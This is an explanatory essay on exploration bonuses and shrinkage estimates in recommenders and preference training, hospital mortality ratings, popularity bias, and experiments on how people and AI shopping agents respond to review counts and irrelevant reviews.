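Companies find it hard to measure what exploration is worth. In an ordinary experiment, a recommender explores by showing little-tested videos to one group of users but doesn't explore for another, and both groups draw on the same pool of videos. If the first group discovers a good new video, the recommender soon shows it to the second group too. Comparing the groups therefore captures the downside of exploring but misses much of the benefit.

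In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) got around this by dividing the videos as well as the users in an experiment at Google, on a short-video platform with billions of users. Each group of users could see only its own share of the videos, and one group's recommender reserved some places for new or little-watched ones. A video lost access to these places after enough positive interactions, and the researchers counted only its success from then on. Over three months, the exploring group had about 50% more videos that passed 10,000 positive interactions, and also about 50% more that passed one million and ten million.

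To test whether a larger stock of successful videos benefits viewers, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of daily users who were probably satisfied, judging by predicted survey answers, fell roughly in line with the loss of successful videos, and the effect grew over time. But losing random videos, including established favourites, is different from gaining new ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit of a larger stock may level off.

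Another of their experiments tested the value of information more directly. They trained one model on data from a recommender that used Thompson sampling and another on data from one that didn't explore, then ran both models without exploration. The first model produced higher user satisfaction, and its lead kept growing over three months. The researchers also put Thompson sampling into the live ranking system for six weeks. Positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

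*Online Matching* describes a YouTube system that explored new videos with 1% or 2% of traffic and used what it learned to recommend the best of them in the rest. Satisfied engagement fell in the exploring traffic, a short-term loss of 0.16% with the 1% version and 0.19% with the 2% version. In the remaining traffic, it rose by 0.08% and 0.15%, respectively. Weighted by traffic, the gains were roughly 40 to 50 times the losses. A test lasting several weeks also found 0.04% more daily users, which is a large number of people on YouTube.

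Exploring can involve both showing more new items and choosing them well. In *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024), a method guided by uncertainty raised the number of likes per showing for new videos, especially those that few people had seen.

A bonus may still be a minor part of the solution. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, increased the exposure of new content. One of its bonuses is

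α / √(1 + β × impressions)

where impressions are the times people have seen the item, and α and β set the size of the bonus and how fast it fades. If β were 0.01, the bonus would halve after 300 impressions and fall to a tenth after 9,900. In one part of the site, this bonus raised engagement with little-explored content by 3.1%, and a more elaborate one based on the content's features added 5.3%. Giving the ranking model better features raised it by 18.5%.

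Pinterest's existing model relied heavily on past engagement, so it underpredicted how much people would like new content. The company's engineers fixed part of this by randomly deleting engagement history from training examples, which forced the model to learn more from the content itself. Gudmundsson and colleagues say that such corrections reduce the need for explicit exploration. When an evaluator systematically underestimates new items, a bonus partly makes up for an error that the developer could fix directly.

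### Optimism in preference training

Reward models can use the same rule. The developer adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty, so the score is r + βu rather than r − βu. *RewardUQ* explains that both can use the same uncertainty estimate, u. Which one helps depends on whether anyone will compare the responses the bonus favours.

Many developers collect comparisons in rounds. The language model writes pairs of responses, annotators pick the better one in each pair, and the developer updates the reward model and trains the language model again. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls the usual form of this process passive, because new kinds of response appear only through the language model's randomness. If the language model gives a kind of answer once in a million attempts, annotators will almost never see it.

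*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes an optimistic version. In each round, the current language model writes one response and the previous round's model writes the other. After an annotator chooses between them, the developer fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and adds a bonus for uncertainty to its scores. The next language model is the one that scores highest with the bonus included, subject to the usual KL penalty.

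Suppose one response has a reward of 3.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and another has 2.6 with an uncertainty of 1.0. With β at 1, their optimistic scores are 3.2 and 3.6, so training makes the second response more common and annotators judge it. If they dislike it, its reward might fall to 1.8 and its uncertainty to 0.4. Its score would then be 2.2, so training would favor the first response.

The same bonus does harm when the dataset is fixed. Training still favours the second response, but nobody judges it, so its score stays at 3.6 and the language model becomes increasingly likely to give a response that people dislike. The bonus also worsens the optimizer's curse by favouring uncertain responses.

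Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend pessimism when the data are fixed and exploration when people can supply new comparisons. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains the difference in terms of coverage. A system that explores creates its own coverage, while one that learns from a fixed dataset has only the coverage that dataset provides.

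Preference training may need new comparisons but no bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that training on the plain estimates can also be efficient. This is partly because, under the KL penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over many responses instead of always giving the highest-scoring one, so some exploration happens anyway. But the paper's experiments had only six possible actions, and a language model has vastly more. Without a bonus, an answer that the original model almost never gives could still go untested for a long time.

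### Who pays, and what can go wrong

One objection is that today's users lose out so that other people can benefit from what is learned. The ten buyers who receive B give up 0.10 stars each on average, and nobody has asked them. For large platforms, the usual reply is that the loss is small and spread widely. YouTube's system regularly changed which traffic it used for exploring, so the loss did not keep falling on the same people. Today's users also benefit from earlier users' trials.

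Platforms can also limit the losses from showing new items. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system in which new items compete only with one another for a set amount of traffic. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports that reserving one place for new content had only a minor effect on short-term engagement and led creators to upload more.

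These replies are weaker for a small shop or a rare purchase. Someone who buys one expensive appliance may never benefit from anyone else's trial. A shop could label the product as new and lower its price to compensate buyers for the risk.

The objection is much stronger when a trial can do lasting harm. B has a 13% chance of deserving less than four stars, while A has almost none. That risk is tolerable for a phone case but not for a kettle that might catch fire. A UCB score does not account for the severity of harm, because a wider spread raises the score however bad the worst outcomes are. Steier gives the example of a clinical trial, which cannot keep assigning patients to a harmful treatment while an algorithm learns.

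Developers can often test an uncertain option in a safer setting first. An annotator can judge a strange response before any user sees it, and a laboratory can test a kettle before a shop sells it. Developers can also limit exploration to options whose lower confidence bound meets a minimum standard, or require a guarantee about the result before putting a system into use. If no safe test exists and the harm would be permanent, the argument for a bonus fails, because better choices later would not undo the damage.

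Sellers can also exploit the bonus by relisting a poor product as new. Suppose an accessory has 200 reviews averaging 3.0 stars. With a bonus of one standard deviation, it scores 3.10. Relisted with no reviews, it would have a posterior mean of 3.73 and a standard deviation of 0.71, for a score of 4.44. More than half of the increase comes from shrinkage, which resets its estimated rating to the average, so removing the bonus would not solve the problem.

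In this example, the relisted product still ranks below A, at 4.69. With a bonus of two standard deviations, it would rank first, at 5.15 to A's 4.79. Two new reviews averaging 3.0 would drop it below A again, so each relisting would gain the seller only a few sales if every buyer left a review. But a seller who can relist for free can do so repeatedly. The YouTube system gives new videos an infinite upper bound until it has some feedback on them, and a shop that did the same would try every relisted product ahead of the established ones.

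The remedy is to use what is already known about a new listing. Pinterest first based its prior for new items on how well the provider's other content had done, and later added signals such as image quality and data from outside the site. If a seller's products usually deserve about 3.0 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a new listing from that seller would score only 3.6 with the two-standard-deviation bonus. Pinterest also stops exploring an item once its upper bound falls below a threshold, and a shop could extend that decision to any listing with matching photos or text. A seller can still open a new account, so the shop may have to give new accounts a smaller bonus, which would also slow down honest newcomers.

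## Whether the amount of evidence is itself a sign of quality

Having few reviews makes a product's quality uncertain, but it could also be a sign that the product is bad. If buyers seek out good kettles, one with only six reviews after two years on sale is probably worse than most, and a shop that ignores the count is ignoring useful information. But if the count depends mainly on advertising, or on which products the shop's own ranking displayed, the shop would be wrong to reward a high count.

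Shrinkage works with either answer, because the number of reviews can help set the prior mean, as county income did for small places in the Census Bureau's estimates. Suppose the prior mean for phone accessories with six reviews is 3.4 stars instead of 3.73. Option B, which averages 4.9 stars, would then score 4.36 instead of 4.48. Option A would stay at about 4.58 for any plausible prior mean because it has 150 reviews.

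The other views depend more on the answer. Correcting for popularity makes sense only to the extent that the amount of evidence reflects exposure rather than quality. If little-tested options are worse on average, penalizing them for thin evidence does less harm and giving them a bonus does more.

Even if the number of reviews is linked to quality, the link may be too weak to change a ranking. Options C and D both average 3.1 stars, C from 154 reviews and D from 29. If accessories with 154 reviews deserved 4.0 stars on average, C would overtake D only if accessories with 29 reviews deserved less than about 3.3.

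### Review counts on Amazon

Powell and colleagues looked for a link between a product's number of reviews and its average score in 15,655,439 Amazon reviews of 356,619 products. They used rank correlations, which run from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two agree. After they controlled for price, the correlations ranged from −0.031 to 0.016.

These values are tiny. If we treat 0.016 as an ordinary correlation, a product whose review count is one standard deviation above the mean would deserve only about 0.01 stars more than average, so Option B's score would barely change. Random noise in the averages can't explain why the values are so small. With around six reviews per product, noise would reduce a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.24, not to 0.02.

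Powell and colleagues accounted for price, which could have hidden a link between review count and quality because better products may cost more and so sell less. Survivorship bias is harder to rule out. If sellers withdraw their worst products early and those products drop out of the data, the remaining lightly reviewed products will look better than lightly reviewed products usually are. The analysis also can't include products that nobody has reviewed.

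New products may also have inflated average ratings if enthusiasts buy first, just as the niche film did when mostly fans rated it. That could cancel out a real tendency for better products to sell more. The age of a listing matters too, since a mediocre case on sale for eight years may have more reviews than an excellent one launched last month.

According to Stanford News' *Online consumers choose inferior products despite evidence of their poor quality*, Powell said the finding doesn't necessarily mean that better products fail to become popular. He claimed that shoppers can't infer anything about quality from the number of reviews. That supports using the same prior mean for products like those he studied, regardless of review count, although the shoppers in his experiments preferred the product with more reviews.

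### Small hospitals and heart attacks

Medicare, the American public health insurer mainly for older people, publishes estimates of how often patients die within 30 days of arriving at each hospital with a heart attack. These estimates have to pool some evidence across hospitals. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) points out that a hospital with two such patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%.

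The model that Medicare adopted gives each patient a probability of death, p, where

log(p / (1 − p)) = hospital effect + effect of the patient's risk factors

The model assumes that hospital effects follow a normal distribution with a single national mean. It therefore pulls every hospital's estimate toward the national average, with the largest shifts for small hospitals.

But small hospitals differ from the average. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals. Adding each hospital's volume, the number of heart-attack patients it treats, improved the predictions.

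George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, repeated the analysis with newer data and let the mean hospital effect depend on volume:

mean effect = γ₀ + γ₁ log(volume + 1)

They estimated γ₁ at −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. A patient with a 15% risk of dying at a typical hospital that treats 500 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years would have about a 21% risk at a typical hospital that treats ten. The model still adjusts each estimate using the hospital's own record, but the starting estimate for a hospital with ten patients is now much worse.

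To test the models, George and colleagues fitted them to two years of data and predicted deaths in the following six months. They took all 1,302 patients from the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals, each of which had treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years. They matched each patient with five of similar age and health from the highest-volume fifth.

| | Deaths at low-volume hospitals | Deaths among similar patients at high-volume hospitals |
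|---|---|---|
| What happened | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with one national mean | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with a mean that depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The original model's prediction for the small hospitals was about four standard errors too low. The model also predicted a gap of only 1.5 percentage points between small and large hospitals, when the actual gap was 8.5.

The matching was important because small hospitals had older and sicker patients. Only 12.4% of all patients at the high-volume hospitals died, so nearly half of the raw gap came from differences in the patients. The rest could still partly reflect differences that Medicare's records don't capture, and George and colleagues do not claim that low volume causes deaths.

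Three patients are too few to check a prediction for one hospital, but small hospitals as a group provide enough data to check whether their predictions are right on average. A shop could check its product scores the same way. If its shrunken scores for thousands of products with few reviews prove too high or too low on average once more reviews arrive, the prior mean for such products is wrong.

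### Objections to using volume

Ash and colleagues, a committee of statisticians advising Medicare, gave high priority to testing targets that depend on hospital characteristics, but they neither endorsed nor rejected the use of volume. One worry was that a model using volume would be unfair to good small hospitals, because it would pull their estimates toward a bad average. That is a real drawback, but a single national mean makes bad small hospitals look better than they are, and their patients bear the risk.

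The committee suggested using several hospital characteristics, so that a well-equipped small hospital isn't treated like a poorly equipped one. George and colleagues tried this by adding nurses per bed, trainee doctors per bed and the ability to perform certain heart procedures. The additions improved the model's predictions overall, but not its average prediction for the low-volume hospitals, which was slightly too high at 29.6%.

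Ash and colleagues also objected that low volume may be a result of poor quality as well as a cause. This hardly matters to a patient choosing a hospital, because low volume is a warning either way. It matters more to a hospital that has improved, since its estimate would still be worse because patients went elsewhere in the past. A bad published estimate could then drive more patients away and worsen the next estimate, like the exposure loop in recommenders. The committee thought volume from earlier periods was likely to be less of a problem. It also suggested using the number of beds, which doesn't vary with recent demand. George and colleagues found that bed numbers were also strongly associated with mortality.

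The link between low volume and worse outcomes may also reflect poor adjustment for patients' health. If small hospitals' patients are sicker in ways that the records don't show, the model would underestimate those hospitals' quality. Matching patients on recorded characteristics can't rule this out.

The link between higher hospital volume and lower mortality varies by condition. *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions* found it for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, but for heart attacks it disappeared above about 610 patients a year. According to HealthDay's *Mortality Linked to Hospital Volume in Acute Conditions*, the researchers warned that volume alone was not a good proxy, because many patients at small hospitals had excellent outcomes. For sepsis, *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* pooled 17 studies and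 found 10% lower odds of death at high-volume hospitals, though results varied widely. Of the 20 studies of hip fractures in *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures*, eight linked higher volume to lower mortality, two linked it to higher mortality and ten found no association.

Medicare's basic approach seems to have changed little. Ten years after Silber and colleagues' paper, *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020) described estimates for small hospitals that were still pulled toward average performance. The choice of target affects hospital payments, because the heart-attack measure counts toward the performance scores that Medicare uses to adjust them in fiscal year 2026 (Quality Reporting Center, 2025).

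The Quality Reporting Center (2026) summarises recent changes to the stroke measure, which include adding patients with private Medicare plans, using two years of data instead of three, and adjusting for more detailed diagnosis codes. None of these changes the value toward which the model pulls small hospitals. A newer measure, for severe obstetric complications, also uses a hierarchical model with an effect for each hospital. Its 34 risk variables all describe patients' condition on arrival, according to a September report from the Quality Reporting Center (2026).

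The hospital and Amazon findings are compatible. Treating more patients may make a hospital's staff more skilled, and large hospitals are more likely to have specialist equipment, whereas getting more reviews does not improve a phone case.

### When popularity follows quality

For songs, films and posts, the count mostly records what people chose, so its value as a sign of quality depends on how they chose. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in 2006 with an online music market called Music Lab. About 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants couldn't see other people's choices. Each of the others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

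All eight worlds started with no downloads, so the same songs should have won in each if popularity simply revealed quality. The researchers measured quality by how often participants who couldn't see download counts chose each song. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest were unpredictable. One song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers made the popularity information more prominent, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

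A download count was therefore good evidence of quality when people chose independently, but much weaker evidence when they could see the count. Music Lab did not test whether showing less popularity information might help. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) explored that question by simulating a market of 1,000 items with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1.

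At each step, a simulated user picks one item. With probability 1 − β, the user goes by quality, and is three times as likely to pick an item of quality 0.9 as one of quality 0.3. With probability β, the user goes by popularity, and the chance of picking the item in position r of the popularity ranking is proportional to

r^(−α)

Ciampaglia and colleagues call α the cost of exploring. At α = 0, users who choose by popularity are equally likely to pick any item. At α = 1, the most popular item gets about 13% of their choices, and at α = 3 it gets about 83%.

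The average quality of the chosen items was about 0.67 when everyone chose by quality, but only 0.5, the same as picking at random, when everyone chose by popularity. For mixtures of the two, popularity usually lowered the average. Following popularity spread choices over many mediocre items when α was low, and concentrated them on items that had become popular early by chance when α was high.

Near α = 1, however, the best result came when users chose by popularity about 30% of the time. Choices based on quality then had time to push good items up the ranking, and choices based on popularity directed more people to those items. This could beat choosing by quality alone because users often picked mediocre items even when they chose by quality.

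In the simulations, popularity remained a fairly good guide to quality over a wide range of β, even in some cases where following it lowered the average quality of what people chose. So an evaluator may be right to use an existing count as evidence of quality and still do harm by showing popular items more often. The model assumes that everyone agrees on quality, which is much less true of music than of heart-attack care.

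Rocío Cañamares and Pablo Castells examined the problem more generally in *Should I Follow the Crowd?* (2018). They showed that whether popularity is a good guide depends on how discovering an item, rating it and liking it are related. A simple version shows why. Suppose a fraction q of N people would like an item, each person has a chance d of discovering it, and those who discover it rate it with probability a if they like it and b if they don't. The expected number of ratings is

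N·d·[q·a + (1 − q)·b]

If d, a and b are the same for every item and people are more likely to rate what they like, better items get more ratings. If people mostly rate to complain, worse items get more. If discovery differs between items, ranking them by number of ratings can put them in almost any order.

Suppose 1,000 people use a film site, and they rate half of the films they discover and like but only 5% of those they dislike. A film that 60% of people would like and 10% discover gets about 32 ratings. A film that 30% would like and 40% discover gets about 74. If 20% of people had discovered each film, the better one would have received about 64 ratings and the other about 37.

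### A test that popularity won

Popularity often does well when researchers test recommenders, which seems to be a reason to trust it. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii (2026) report an extreme case in *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems*. They recommended ten films to each of 500 users, treating them as new users the system knew very little about, and repeated the test with three random seeds. A list counted as a hit if it contained at least one film the user had rated four stars or higher.

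| Method | Users with at least one hit |
|---|---|
| Most popular films | 26.8% |
| Films whose descriptions best matched the user's profile | 10.1% |
| Random films | 2.3% |
| Language-model reranker | 0.8% |

The reranker's result is weak evidence about current language models. The reranker had only 22 million parameters, and its developers had trained it to match web searches with passages of text, not people with films. It also had to choose from a poor shortlist made by another model. Without reranking, the top ten films on that shortlist produced a hit for just 1.1% of users.

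Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii blame the shortlist for most of the failure, but some of their figures look wrong. They report that the first 200 films in both the popularity ranking and the random ranking contained 60.9% of the films a user liked. A random 200 out of 49,157 films should contain about 0.4% of them. Their comparison between the shortlist and the other methods is therefore unreliable, even if the hit rates are correct.

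The reranker itself tended to give well-documented films higher scores. Of 50 errors the researchers inspected, 13 involved higher scores for films with long lists of descriptive tags, and 11 involved inflated scores for extremely popular films.

Popularity's lead over the other methods is also partly a product of the test. Users could only rate films they had come across, so recommending a film that a user would have loved but had never seen counted as a failure. Suppose 30% of people would love each of two films, a blockbuster that half of users have seen and an obscure film that 2% have seen, and everyone rates what they see. Recommending the blockbuster to everybody would count as a hit for 15% of users, compared with 0.6% for the obscure film. Even if 60% of people would love the obscure film, its hit rate would be only 1.2%.

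Such a test measures how well a method predicts what people found and liked without its help, not how well it helps them find something good. Cañamares and Castells collected data without the usual exposure biases and showed that a conventional test could contradict the results from unbiased ratings. Because of this bias, we can't tell from the 26.8% how much of popularity's success came from quality. The bias doesn't explain why the reranker did worse than random choice, though, because most randomly chosen films are obscure too.

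A site could find out from ratings of randomly chosen films, the kind of test data Schnabel and colleagues used. Those ratings would also show whether films with few existing ratings are worse on average and should therefore get a lower prior mean.

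## Whether AI judges weigh evidence or only notice its presence

On Amazon, an accessory's review count has almost no relation to its average rating. An AI judge choosing between accessories should therefore use the count only to decide how far to trust the average. Extra reviews that leave the average unchanged should raise the score of a good product and lower the score of a bad one. A judge that treats a higher review count as a sign of quality would raise both scores.

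### What doubling the reviews should do

Under the shrinkage formula, going from n reviews to 2n with the same average, x̄, changes a product's score by

(x̄ − m) × nk / [(n + k)(2n + k)]

The fraction is always positive, so the direction of the change depends only on whether the product's average is above or below the prior mean, m. The table applies this to phone accessories, with m at 3.73 and k at 3.4. The last column is for an evaluator that also subtracts one posterior standard deviation from each score.

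| Average rating | Reviews | Change from shrinkage alone | Change with a penalty for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 6 to 12 | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| 4.6 | 150 to 300 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| 3.1 | 6 to 12 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| 3.1 | 150 to 300 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| 2.0 | 6 to 12 | −0.24 | −0.15 |

As with options C and D, a penalty for uncertainty can put the more-reviewed of two 3.1-star products ahead, so an evaluator that favours it may be applying such a penalty rather than making a mistake. A two-star product with few reviews gives a clearer test, because six more reviews should lower its score unless the penalty is larger than about 2.6 standard deviations, which would be extreme.

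### How people respond to review counts

Powell and colleagues ran a version of this test on people in 2017. Participants saw two fictitious phone cases, each with only an average rating and a number of reviews, and rated how strongly they preferred one to the other. When both cases had 3.1 stars, like options C and D, over 90% of participants chose the one with more reviews. Under the researchers' Bayesian model, the case with fewer reviews had a 60% chance of being better.

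The mistake was common but made little difference, since C and D have almost the same score after shrinkage. A shopper who always chose the case with more reviews would make worse mistakes when the ratings differed, and people often chose that case even when its rating was slightly lower.

Heck, Seiling and Bröder repeated the experiment in *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited* with 244 people and a wider range of average ratings, from 2.5 to 4.9 stars. Each participant made 75 comparisons between a case with about 150 reviews and one with about 25. When the two averages were equal, more than 80% chose the case with more reviews, however good or bad the shared rating was. Under the Bayesian model, the chance that it was better was around 50%.

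The preference for the more-reviewed case had limits, as a large enough difference in ratings usually outweighed the difference in reviews. When the ratings were within 0.3 stars and the Bayesian model favoured the less-reviewed case, people chose the more-reviewed one 70.5% of the time. When Heck and colleagues included rating gaps of up to 1.8 stars, that figure fell to 38.5%.

Powell and colleagues explained the results with a simple sum, in which people give a product separate credit for its rating and its popularity. Heck and colleagues found that it also matters whether the two cues agree. People chose quickly and confidently when the product with more reviews also had the higher rating. When it had a slightly lower rating, they were slower and split about evenly between the two products. Heck and colleagues think that people look for a coherent picture, and that conflicting cues make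 one harder to form. The sum explained about 54% of the variation in preference ratings, and allowing for agreement between the cues explained another 6%.

In Heck and colleagues' account, the effect of extra reviews depends on whether the product with more reviews also has the higher rating, whereas shrinkage requires it to depend on whether that product is better than average. Their account treats two bad products with equal ratings as a case of agreement, so people would confidently choose the one with more reviews.

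Caution could explain some of this. At 2.5 stars, a penalty of about 0.9 posterior standard deviations is enough to rank a case with 150 reviews above one with 25. But a modest penalty should produce a much weaker preference among bad products than among good ones. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the more-reviewed case leads by 0.25 stars when both average 4.9, but by only 0.02 when both average 2.5. More than 80% of people chose the more-reviewed case at both ends of the range, so either their penalty was much larger or they valued popularity itself.

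In experiments by Tan, Basu and Savani (2023), people who had just seen highly variable rainfall, temperatures or dice rolls were more inclined to pick a popular option over a better-rated one. They also felt less anxious if they received the popular option. These results give some evidence that people choose popular options out of caution, though people can feel safer with a product without correctly estimating its risks.

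### What review counts are worth to AI shoppers

The mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built in 2025 provides comparable figures for AI agents. Besides rewriting descriptions, they ran a larger experiment in which they randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews, position on the page and badges. They generated 500 arrangements in each of eight product categories and recorded the agents' choices. They then fitted a formula in which the chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U, where

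U = a × rating + b × ln(number of reviews) + terms for price, position, badges and the product itself

Because the changes were random, a and b measure how the agents respond to the numbers, not how good the products with high numbers are. The last two columns below follow from the published coefficients.

| Agent | a (rating) | b (log of reviews) | Value of doubling the reviews, in stars | New share for a product chosen 10% of the time |
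|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.913 | 0.415 | 0.059 | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.300 | 0.739 | 0.062 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.388 | 0.501 | 0.064 | 13.6% |

The value of doubling the number of reviews, measured in stars, is b times the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), divided by a. The three agents differ a lot in how strongly they respond to ratings and reviews, but for each one, doubling the reviews has about the same effect as raising the rating by 0.06 stars.

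This is the right order of magnitude. For a 4.6-star phone accessory that starts with around 20 reviews, shrinkage makes doubling the number of reviews worth about 0.06 stars. Going from six reviews to 12 should have twice the effect it has on the agents, and going from 150 to 300 should have about a sixth of the effect. The comparison is rough because the prior for phone accessories may not suit toothpaste or washing machines.

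In the earlier examples, option A has 4.6 stars from 150 reviews and option B has 4.9 stars from six. The coefficients imply that the agents would pick B 50% to 53% of the time if these were the only two products and were otherwise identical. Shrinkage favours A by only a tenth of a star, so an even split is reasonable. The agents would pick the more-reviewed product 67% to 77% of the time when choosing between C and D, which both average 3.1 stars. Powell's human participants did so over 90% of the time.

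However, the figures for C and D follow from the form of the equation, not from observed choices between bad products. The equation gives the number of reviews the same coefficient whatever the rating. If extra reviews helped good products a lot and hurt bad ones a little, the fitted coefficient would be a positive average of the two effects, and the equation would not show the reversal. Allouah and colleagues also kept their changes small enough to leave the product range realistic, so the data may include few badly rated products.

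Adding one more term would test for a change of sign:

c × (rating − m) × ln(number of reviews)

An agent that used review counts only to judge how reliable a rating is would have a positive c and a b close to zero. An agent that treated reviews as a bonus would have a positive b and a c close to zero. Allouah and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could test this. So far, the experiment shows that these agents prefer products with more reviews on average, but not whether they do so because more reviews make a rating more reliable.

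Other results from the same shop make careful weighing seem less likely. When eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the other seven 28.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 15% of the time. An "Overall Pick" badge on a product had as much effect on Claude Sonnet 4 as multiplying its number of reviews by 13. The multiple was about 3 for GPT-4.1 and 44 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers placed the badge at random, so it contained no information, although the agents couldn't have known that. On a real site, such a badge might reflect sales or ratings that the agent can already see, and the agent would then be counting the same evidence twice.

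All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even within that year, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a substantial share of purchases between products and changed its preferred row on the page from the bottom to the top.

### Reviews that should have made no difference

Adding reviews irrelevant to the decision is a cleaner way to separate the presence of evidence from its content. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu did this in *Reading Too Much into Context* (September 2026) with 24 shopping tasks. Each task gave a model the prices and specifications of two products and asked for the cheapest one that met every requirement. In one, a shopper needs a charger with at least 65 watts. Charger A provides 65 watts for 49 Australian dollars and Charger B provides 60 watts for 44, so the answer is A.

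Before some of the tasks, the model read three short reviews of one of the two products. The reviews praised or criticised things like packaging, the lettering on labels or the manner of customer service. An AI model wrote them without access to the prices or specifications, and the researchers checked that none mentioned damage or malfunction. The reviews therefore did not change the right answer.

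Without reviews, the models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.1%. The table shows how many percentage points the reviews added.

| Product that the reviews discussed | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The right product | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| The wrong product | +19.2 | +17.1 |

Criticising the wrong product made all five models more likely to choose it. Averaged over both products, replacing criticism with praise raised the probability of choosing the reviewed product by only 2.2 points. Changing which product the reviews discussed moved the probability by 16.9 points.

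This looks like strong evidence that the models noticed the reviews without weighing them, but the four results do not all fit a rule that any attention helps a product. Under that rule, reviews of the right product should have reduced the error rate, which could have fallen by up to nine points but on average did not fall. The reviews may have helped the wrong product by distracting the models from checking the requirements, which would mostly hurt a product that meets them.

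The effect also varied by model. The five models had between about four billion and 70 billion parameters. When the reviews discussed the wrong product, the effect was only about 3.5 points for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 16 to 30 points for the other four. All five had to answer with a single label, without reasoning first. Zheng and colleagues did not test newer commercial models on the shopping tasks, so the 19-point figure may be too high for those models.

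Another part of the study asked models to choose between a more cautious and a less cautious way of running an everyday operation, and newer models were easily swayed. With no extra reading, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious action about half the time. It almost never did so after reading an account of failures in unrelated workplaces, but did so 67% of the time after reading a favourable account. Since good and bad reports pushed the choices in opposite directions, the models can evidently tell the two apart, but they are worse at recognising when a report is about something else.

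A one-sentence warning to evaluate outside information critically reduced the effect of unfavourable accounts on five open models from 14.1 points to 8.9, but the effect of favourable accounts rose slightly, from 21.5 points to 22.9. Some of the improvement doesn't show that the models used the text any better, because the warning also made them more cautious when they had read nothing, which narrowed the gap between the two conditions.

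In a third set of tasks, models read real opinions from Reddit on questions such as whether to buy or rent a home. A reminder to stay objective reduced the gap between models that had read opposite opinions by 15% to 20%, with the gap on housing falling from 55.5 points to 46.5. Zheng and colleagues did not try either warning on the shopping tasks, but Allouah and colleagues found that their shopping agents still favoured certain positions on the page after being told to ignore position.

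### Fame as a substitute for knowledge

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use fame in place of facts. In October 2025 they asked ten models, with one billion to 32 billion parameters, questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They also asked each model for the individual figures, such as each river's length, and measured fame by page views.

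Famous rivers do tend to be longer, so a model could get many of these answers right by picking the famous one. To separate fame from knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions in which the more famous item was the larger one exactly half the time. They balanced the order of the items, their associations with words such as "longest", and the accuracy of the model's own figures in the same way. They then calculated a risk ratio:

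share correct when the larger item is more famous / share correct when it is less famous

Accuracy was about 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when fame pointed to the correct answer as when it pointed to the wrong one. For example, a model with a ratio of 1.2 might be right 66% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. The order of the two items had a larger effect than fame, with a ratio of almost 2 for one small model.

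Half the question wordings asked for the smaller item. A model that just named the more famous item would gain on half the questions and lose on the other half, leaving a ratio near 1. The result therefore suggests an assumption that famous things are bigger, rather than a general preference for naming them.

That assumption is reasonable for a model that has no better information, but these models often had some. Ranking the items by a model's own figures gave more correct answers than its direct comparisons, so the models were ignoring good evidence in favour of weaker cues. The largest models followed their own figures more, especially when those figures were accurate, and reasoning step by step had the same effect on models of every size. Better models thus fall back on fame less often, at least for facts with a definite answer. The experiments did not test judgements of quality, for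 which there is usually no such figure.

### Unknown odds

If AI judges dislike uncertainty itself, they should avoid uncertain options even when there are no reviews, fame or descriptions to notice. Economists test for this dislike with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of black and white. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning color is black or white.

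No estimate of the second urn's mix can justify both choices. Preferring the first urn when black wins implies a belief that the chance of black in the second urn is below 50%. Preferring it again when white wins implies the same about white, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 experiments by Oechssler and Roomets, in which a median of 59% of participants showed it.

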